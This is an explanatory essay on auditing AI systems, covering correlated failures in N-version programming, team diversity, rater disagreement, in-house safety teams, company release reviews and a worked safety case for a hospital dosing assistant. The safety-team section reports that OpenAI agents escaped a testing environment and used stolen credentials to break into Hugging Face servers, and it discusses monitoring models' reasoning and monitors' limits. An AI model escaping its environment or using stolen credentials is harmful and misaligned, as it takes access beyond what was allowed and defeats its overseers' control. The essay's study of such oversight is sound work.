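Honest auditors may still overlook the same fault, so a vendor might hire two teams to work separately. The benefit depends on the teams making different mistakes, as it does in N-version programming, where separately written programs vote on the result. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and some Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

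In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they already trusted.

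Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs written at different universities could still fail the same tests. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed all of those too. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed the same test.

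About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two arrangements in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone, or testing may have caught the unusual mistakes and missed the common ones. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others also made.

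Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. Their original conclusion covered only one small task, and they said that N-version programming might still be reliable enough if engineers used more versions.

Their published counts also show that a second program helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed 702 of the million tests, while a pair failed together on only 13. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together on an average of 0.4 tests, so assuming independence would have meant underestimating the risk of a joint failure by a factor of more than 30.

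### Hiring a second team

The same reasoning applies to two teams of auditors. Suppose each has a probability m of missing the fixed-dose habit, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If m is 20% and the teams are independent (ρ = 0), both miss the fault 4% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because they took the same courses and begin by sampling ordinary orders, both miss it 12% of the time. If the vendor then replaces one of them with a weaker team that misses the fault 40% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it falls to 8%, so the weaker team is the better choice here.

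These figures are invented, and Knight and Leveson studied people who write programs rather than people who examine them. But they suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on any difficult intellectual problem, which would include auditing a neural network.

A second opinion on a program used to be expensive, because writing several versions cost several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with many versions again. A vendor could also have one AI model check another. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) presents evidence that models from the same family are substantially more correlated than models from different families, so the vendor should avoid using a checker from the same family as the model being checked.

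### Diversity and ability in theory

If different mistakes are valuable, a vendor might recruit people who think differently, even if they are somewhat less able. Hong and Page gave the best-known argument for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

Their model is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Higher points represent better solutions. A problem solver has three step lengths, such as 4, 5 and 12, and tries each in turn, moving whenever a step leads to a higher point. The solver stops when no step leads higher. In a group, the next solver continues from there, and the group stops when no member can find a higher point.

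In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran this model on 1,000 random rings. Nine solvers chosen at random reached an average height of 94.8, while the nine best individuals reached 92.5. The random group won 97.6% of the time. The best individuals were too similar. On one ring, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others could seldom help.

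Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She explains that the theorem assumes that each solver sometimes gets stuck, that all of them together never do, and that a second copy of a solver adds nothing. Suppose there are six different solvers. A group of 50 drawn at random, with repeats, almost certainly includes all six. The best 50 out of 10,000 drawn the same way are almost certainly all copies of the best solver. The random group does better, but an employer can learn nothing from this, because nobody can hire 50 copies of one applicant.

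Thompson accepted that the simulation worked but credited its result to randomness rather than diversity. Groups built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random group. Kuehn replied in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* that Thompson's mathematical criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but agreed that the point about randomness was valuable.

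Grim and colleagues raise an objection that matters more for hiring. When a ring's heights are random, success on it doesn't predict how a solver will do on the next one, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar heights, skill began to carry over from one ring to another, and groups of experts typically beat diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't reliably show when.

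It therefore matters for AI auditing how much skill at finding one fault helps an auditor find the next. The auditing games suggest that it helps only partly, because a tool's usefulness varied with the behavior researchers had planted and how they had planted it. This is a reason to want auditors who use different methods, but not a reason to value variety over competence.

The model also makes teamwork look easier than it is. The solvers see the same heights, so they all agree on what counts as an improvement, and the group moves as soon as one member finds a higher point. In a company, people may disagree about whether something is a fault, and a manager may decide not to fix it.

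### Biased data and the engineers who use it

People often expect a demographically varied team to notice bias that a uniform team would miss. Studies of other kinds of groups offer some support for this. For example, *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (2024) cites research in which racially diverse juries shared more information.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them in a university training programme and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the kind of biographical facts found in a job application. The researchers applied the programs to 20,000 people whose test scores they knew. They also tested whether changing only a person's recorded gender changed the prediction.

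The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups. The first got training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often does, and the second got data without this problem. The third got the flawed data with a warning about bias, and the fourth got the same data and warning with a short, plain guide to correcting bias.

Flawed data caused most of the bias. Good data also made engineers work harder, which accounted for a third of its benefit. The warning made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the warning.

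Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, but only about 20 of the engineers (about 5%) were Black or Latino, too few to draw much of a conclusion about those groups. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same errors than a man's and a woman's were, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions combined equally good information with different errors.

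Averaging two programs' results reduces error more when their errors are less correlated. If the errors have the same variance and correlation ρ, averaging multiplies that variance by (1 + ρ)/2. The variance falls by half if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 10% if their correlation is 0.8.

Averaging cannot remove an error that everybody makes because they used the same data. If nearly all the accepted drafts used to train the hospital assistant were for adults, engineers of any background could train a model that gives toddlers adult doses. Somebody has to check which patients the data leaves out. A varied team may be more likely to think of checking, but this experiment did not test that.

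### Who decides what is unsafe

Some AI faults, such as a wrong dose, are matters of fact, but many others are matters of judgment, and people's judgments differ with their backgrounds. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google asked 637 people to rate how harmful they found images that AI had made from written requests. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and gave each person about 50 of the 1,000 images.

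The raters disagreed a great deal, with an overall reliability score of 0.24, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Differences between broad groups were real but small. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The gaps narrowed when raters judged how harmful others would find an image.

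Narrower groups sometimes had more distinct views. Black raters under 28 agreed with each other about 1.4 times as much as they did with everyone else. For most other demographic combinations, the ratio was close to 1. The researchers had picked images on which earlier raters were split, so people would probably agree more about ordinary ones. Even so, the ratings differed considerably from those of raters trained in a safety policy, which suggests that a vendor relying only on trained raters could miss harms that some users would recognise.

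Which differences between raters matter depends on the material they rate. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) draws on 107,620 online comments for which religious leaning, age and sexuality had the most significant effects on toxicity ratings. Demographic categories are also a rough substitute for what people believe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviews research in which raters' moral values, or their individual rating habits, predicted their safety judgments better than demographics did. Vendors use demographics partly because values are expensive to measure. The paper's own analysis shows that culture matters even for general safety questions not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

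Hiring experts does not guarantee a common standard either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's answers. One gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The stricter expert gave 332 of 360 answers a 2 for how well they kept appropriate boundaries, while the more generous one gave scores from 3 to 5. Both were consistent, but they had different ideas of what good care required. Averaging their scores would hide this disagreement, and a vendor that hired only one of them would adopt that expert's standard, perhaps without knowing there was another.

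### Naming companies in public

Gender Shades, a well-known outside audit, compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis software by sex and skin type, looking for a pattern that an overall accuracy score would hide. The auditors needed only black-box access. They published the results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii by name, and vendors changed their products.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again. Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the largest improvement, had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women but only 8.7% of subjects overall, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%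 and 6.6%.

The difference suggests that public embarrassment worked, but the named companies weren't chosen at random and may already have planned improvements. They also knew which set of photographs the auditors had used, so part of the gain could be specific to that set. Still, this is good evidence for testing, because the auditors found a serious fault through a well-chosen comparison, without seeing the software's internals.

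The audit did not have to explain the errors. The vendors had the models and the training data, and they made the repairs. Outsiders could leave this work to them because a score for each group was enough to show that something was wrong, and the same test could be run again after the repairs. Outsiders would have much less to publish about a fault that appears once in a million uses.

### A children's nurse on the audit team

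A team with more varied experience can recognise a wider range of faults. Suppose the hospital vendor adds a children's nurse to a team of machine learning auditors, and the nurse asks how many of the 10,000 test orders were for toddlers. The other auditors may never have thought of this question, and it could be more useful than another month of their work.

But somebody has to open the test set to answer the question, and examine the training drafts or the model to explain the fault. The nurse's experience doesn't provide the access or the technical knowledge to do that. The nurse also can't stop the release. The face-analysis auditors could publish their results and let customers and journalists put pressure on the vendors, but a nurse bound by a confidentiality agreement can only tell a manager. What happens then depends on how seriously the company takes people who raise such concerns.

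## Interviews and departures: the limits of in-house safety teams

Many AI vendors already employ people to raise concerns like the nurse's. At consumer technology companies, these people often work in an ethics or "responsible AI" team, which looks for bias, privacy problems and similar harms in products. At frontier laboratories, they usually work in a safety team, which also studies dangerous abilities and the risk that people will lose control of a model.

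In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe the jobs they had at OpenAI before it dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. When monitoring became harder with OpenAI's Astra models, he investigated why. Wang helped lead a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Balesni evaluated models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended.

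Korbak was trying to understand a system as well as test it, so a vendor might think its own safety team is enough. The team already has access to the weights, the training records and the people who made the decisions, and no secrets have to leave the company. It can also fix what it finds. A safety engineer who discovered the fixed-dose habit could add children's orders to the training data and retrain the assistant, while an outside auditor could only recommend this.

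But retraining might delay the next release, and the engineer's managers might refuse. Interviews, resignations and dismissals provide some evidence of what happens then.

### Interviews with ethics staff

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed people leading ethics work inside technology companies. They found that this work conflicted with the industry's older beliefs that talented people deserve to be in charge, that technology can solve most problems, and that the market should decide. They warned that these beliefs could absorb the ethics work. At the hospital vendor, for example, the nurse's question about toddlers might become a feature request that managers would rank by how much hospitals would pay for it.

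For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed industry practitioners, focusing on major companies that develop or use AI. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they followed a list of topics but allowed follow-up questions. The researchers wanted to know which parts of a company's structure help or hinder responsible-AI work, what structure practitioners would prefer, and how a company could move to it from its current one.

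*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another interview-based study of AI ethics workers, describes companies whose ethics policies had little connection to their practices. Ethics workers had little formal authority, so they had to rely on influence and charisma in workplaces that put products and performance figures first. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to campaign for support within the company. This put them at personal risk, which could be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds.

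A company that relies on its engineers' charisma to get faults fixed will handle similar faults differently. Managers may fix a fault found by a popular engineer but not an equally serious one found by a shy engineer. The company may also lose its ability to deal with a whole class of faults when one persuasive person leaves.

These studies mostly concern ethics staff. Safety teams at frontier laboratories may have more influence, because executives there often say their products could be catastrophic. Much of the recent evidence about those teams comes from journalists and people who have left.

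### Teams that companies closed

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at several technology companies. Executives support a safety or ethics team for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. Some of its members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Platformer reported a similar case at Google, whose ethical AI team lost both its leaders within three months. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021.

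OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known later case. In mid-2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to this team, which was supposed to prevent AI from disempowering humanity or causing its extinction. According to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew, the team got about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Both its leaders left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then folded the team into its wider research.

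By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to a former researcher quoted in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left that October and cited limits on publishing as one reason. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee who said that Aleksander Mądry, another safety leader who was reassigned, was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". In February 2026, OpenAI broke up a seven-person alignment team, according to the blog Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). The team's leader became "chief futurist", a role with no staff.

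Closing a safety team does not necessarily end its work. A safety researcher who moves into the group that trains the models may have more influence there than in a separate department. But outsiders can no longer ask what the team's budget is or whether its leader is satisfied. An auditor with access to company records could compare the team's projects before it closed with what its former members did afterwards, to check whether the work continued.

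### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a testing environment. To get information for a task, they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the attack as the start of a wider dispute about safety inside AI companies.

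Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about security by email months earlier. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Independent researchers also found several security flaws, and OpenAI at first dismissed those findings too. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

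The emails are stronger evidence than a general complaint about culture because the employees gave their warning in writing before the attack. But hindsight makes the executives' decision look easier than it was. A large company receives many warnings, and reporters have little reason to write about those that executives acted on or those that proved groundless. The emails show that executives overruled a warning that mattered, but not how often they do so.

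### Three resignations

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building, but feel that their companies are trapped in a race and that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

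Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, not on a safety team. Coxon objected that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to move fast, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

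Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The probability is a personal estimate, but the admission about the plan came from the person in charge of the work, who was not defending a decision to resign.

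David Robinson quit OpenAI in early October after three and a half years there, having written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. In an Atlantic essay quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Robinson praises former colleagues as smart and hard-working but argues that OpenAI has "thrived by trial and error" and is sprinting from one launch to the next. Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

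OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to work this way "but other people do", which bears on whom a vendor should hire. An engineer who has run safety reviews at a nuclear plant may know little about neural networks but could still notice that one product manager can turn off the dose ceiling.

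### The dismissals at OpenAI

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed them and Wang, and the three published their letter a week later. Forlini (2026) gives each side's account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

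Korbak says OpenAI gave a reason only verbally, which was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang says OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email. The company had granted her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents, and that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

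The three deny leaking information to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's models. They also say OpenAI never asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board.

OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR or the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

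Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. They asked the company to keep its chief executive's September promise of employee-like access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment.

Whoever is right, the dispute could make future audits harder. Outside auditors learn much of what matters from employees, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and they ask the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. A vendor could do this before an audit starts, and let auditors interview staff without a manager present. It would still have to punish real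 leaks, since an evaluator who receives secrets through an unofficial channel may not know to protect them.

Concern about reprisals predates this case. In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reproduced. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But anonymity offers little protection to a specialist. If only two people at the hospital vendor have studied the dosing code, their manager will easily guess who called the hotline about it.

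### Whether to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged researchers who care most about safety to leave frontier companies. He argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he once played down similar dangers to keep doing work he loved. Bengio also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers, so it could hire those who leave.

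Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". Korbak and colleagues likewise write that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and even after being dismissed, they urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Staff can also influence a release. In the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

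The disagreement is partly about how many reported faults managers fix. Suppose an experienced safety engineer finds ten serious faults a year and a replacement would find six. If managers fix half of them, the engineer gets five fixed and the replacement gets three, so the departure leaves two more faults in the product each year. If managers fix only one in ten, the departure leaves 0.4 more. The engineer might easily do more good than that at an outside evaluator, if the evaluator has enough access to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed.

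The knowledge of engineers who leave also goes out of date quickly. Frontier developers replace their models so often that within a year a former employee may know little about the company's current systems.

Departures give outside organisations experienced staff, as when Benton joined METR, but they also make those organisations look less independent. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that many safety research groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Sceptics in the industry say METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic are one reason Anthropic's competitors could not accept it as an evaluator.

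### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign publicly are not a random sample of safety staff. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff and managers ignore the warnings of 20. If 10 of those 20 resign publicly, and 3 of the other 180 do, then 10 of the 13 public resignations (77%) will come from people whose warnings managers ignored. A newspaper reader might conclude that most safety staff have their warnings ignored, although this happened to only 10% of them.

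Staff accounts can understate safety problems because employees who fear dismissal, own shares in the company or have signed confidentiality agreements may keep serious concerns to themselves. Interview studies can be biased in either direction, since people may volunteer because they have a grievance or decline because they are afraid.

Evidence from current employees helps a little. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about controlling the speed of AI progress. The signers did not have to resign to express a view, but they also chose whether to sign, and concern about the speed of progress is not a complaint about the safety team.

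Most of the recent cases also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about a medical software firm, where the safety team may be one person and the main pressure may come from a hospital's deadline. An anonymous survey asking all safety staff at several vendors how often managers had overruled them, and what happened next, would give a much better estimate of how common these problems are.

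### Failures of knowledge and of authority

A safety team can fail because nobody in it knows about a problem, or because its members know and cannot make anyone act. The hospital vendor has one fault of each kind. Nobody there has noticed the fixed-dose habit, while the nurses' complaints and the product manager's decision to switch off the filter are no secret. The cases at frontier companies divide in a similar way:

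| Problem | What insiders knew | What they lacked | What an auditor could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security before the Hugging Face attack | Two employees had warned executives | Authority to delay the tests | A report to the board about the warning |
| Superalignment's computing power | How much the team was getting | Authority over the budget | A comparison of the promise with usage records |
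| Astra models that are harder to monitor | Monitoring had become harder | An explanation, at least at first | Another team's ideas, if it had similar access |
| Aligning superintelligence | They had no plan | A method that works | Little beyond confirming the gap |
| The race between companies | The dangers | Power over competitors | Evidence that each company is keeping to a shared limit |

Auditors can help fill gaps in a team's knowledge when they have a skill or point of view the team lacks, as the children's nurse does. But they usually start out knowing less than the staff, and they cannot supply a method that nobody has invented.

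Independent auditors can do more when a manager is keeping bad news from someone who would act on it. If OpenAI's board had not heard about the employees' emails and would have delayed the tests, an auditor reporting to the board could have made a difference. An auditor would have helped much less if the directors had known and still wanted the models out on time. OpenAI initially dismissed the independent researchers' findings as well as its own employees' warnings, so independence alone was not enough to make executives listen. An auditor would also need a formal part in the decision to release a model, or the right to tell a regulator or the public when the company goes ahead despite the auditor's objections.

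## Company documents: how releases are reviewed

Whether an engineer's warning can delay a release depends on who has to hear it and who may overrule it. Frontier developers publish some of their rules on this in safety frameworks. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds protections. They also describe what the company will do before releasing a model that reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

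### How severe is severe

The thresholds for harm are high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in September 2026, counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three model abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

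The hospital assistant would probably fall below both thresholds. A dosing fault that killed one patient a month would kill 60 people in five years without causing a single incident of that size. A vendor that builds a medical product on a frontier model therefore can't treat the developer's review as evidence about doses. It needs its own review, though it could copy parts of the developer's procedure.

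### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI starts a review when a new or updated deployment could plausibly cross a threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and large changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. But when OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model it has already judged to be below the "High" threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no further measures. This exemption makes sense if the concern is new abilities, but it would not help with a fault like the fixed-dose habit, which came from fine-tuning and made the assistant no more capable.

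OpenAI's staff gather the evidence by running automated tests with pass marks set in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because refusals could hide what the model can do. The company treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to bring it out. The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model seems likely to reach a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each to a protection, and estimates the remaining risk.

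Accounts differ on who now does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, then reviews both reports. It can ask for deeper research, such as expert attacks on the safeguards or tests by outsiders, and seek independent opinions on the evidence. Finally, it recommends release, more testing, or different conditions.

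The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. Leadership can also decide without the group, which in the framework's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership therefore chooses the main people inside the company who challenge its decisions.

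The board may reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee may review them and demand reports. But the framework doesn't require the board or the committee to approve a launch, or require anyone to tell them before launch that leadership has rejected the advisory group's advice. If the board finds out afterwards, it can still order the company to withdraw the product, but customers will already be using it and someone may have stolen a copy.

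An engineer who disagrees has fewer options. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. This helps more when somebody broke the rules than when everybody followed them and the engineer thinks the conclusion is wrong.

The newer governance framework adds a useful requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. This is hard to do well without understanding the system. For the hospital assistant, an honest version might be "acceptable while the dose ceiling is switched on and the hospital treats only adults". The writer would need to have noticed the fixed-dose habit to include the condition about adults.

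### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this promise and Anthropic's substantial rewrite of the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has detailed rules for when the company writes Risk Reports assessing the dangers from its models, what it may redact, and how outsiders review the reports.

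Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had a say in those outside reviews. The trust is separate from management and elects some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's record of changes, it can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, and receives regular briefings. Under its own framework, OpenAI commits to outside evaluation only if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable evaluators are available. Anthropic's arrangement is more independent on this point, but the company still proposes the reviewers, and the trustees depend partly on its briefings to know when to request a review.

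Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff carry out a safety case review before any external launch. The review includes detailed analyses of how they have reduced the risks to manageable levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). The Launch Review forum approves model releases, and Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) says the company also reviews the launch of applications built on the models. Reviewing applications separately is sensible, because a model with no dangerous abilities can still be used in a dangerous medical product.

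In April, Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but calls that section "thin". It also criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
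|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review? | A deployment that might cross a threshold existing safeguards don't address | The policy's rules on the scope and timing of Risk Reports | A model that reaches a critical capability level, before external launch |
| What evidence do reviewers get? | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Report | Safety case |
| Who challenges it? | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if the company wants them | External reviewers, whom the trust must approve | Staff who review the safety case |
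| Who approves a release or can intervene? | Chief executive decides; board may reverse | Trust can request an external review | Launch Review forum approves |
| What reaches people above management? | Board committee sees the process and can demand reports | Trust receives regular briefings | Limited accountability to outsiders, according to the commentary |
| Does it cover internal use? | Some powerful internal agents; all development at the "Critical" level | October 2026 incident report included internal use | Some large internal deployments that could speed up AI research |

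### The safety case

A safety case is the most demanding way for a company to present evidence to its reviewers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument that must be defensible and apply to a given context. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries. Unlike a test report, a safety case must explain why the results justify the release, so reviewers can challenge the reasoning as well as the numbers.

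Under OpenAI's framework, staff might argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own initiative because it can't act alone, has good values, follows even vague instructions, would be caught by monitors, or lacks the permissions to do damage. Each claim needs its own evidence. To test the monitors, testers could train a deliberately hostile model and see whether the monitors detect it. To support the claim that a model has good values, staff would have to show that it avoids harm in situations it has never encountered. No finite set of tests can fully cover those situations, so evidence about how the model makes its choices would be especially valuable.

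Here is part of a safety case for the hospital assistant, in which all the figures are invented. The vendor wants to show that a wrong dose will reach a patient less than once in a million orders.

| Claim | Vendor's evidence | What a reviewer who understood the system would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets fewer than 3 doses in 10,000 wrong | 10,000 test cases with no errors | Does it multiply by body weight, or write the usual adult dose? How many cases were small children? |
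| The dose ceiling blocks 99% of wrong doses | It blocked 990 of 1,000 deliberate overdoses | Who can turn it off? What stops a dose that is too low? |
| A nurse catches nine in ten of the rest | A trial with errors hidden among good drafts | Did the nurses know it was a trial? Do they still check after six months of good drafts? |
| The hospital uses the system that the vendor tested | A version number in the release file | Has the laboratory changed the underlying model since? |

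The vendor multiplies the three failure rates:

3/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 3 in 10 million

That is well within the target. In a hospital group that sends 10,000 orders a week, a wrong dose would reach a patient about once every six years.

But the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose that in 1 order in 20,000, a child's record gives an adult's age. The assistant writes an adult dose, and the filter allows it because it reads the same record. Only the nurse can then catch the error, so wrong doses reach patients in 5 orders per million, or between two and three times a year. This is about 17 times the vendor's estimate, even though each of the vendor's figures may be accurate for the tests behind it. If a product manager turns the filter off, the rate from ordinary errors alone rises a hundredfold, to about 16 a year.

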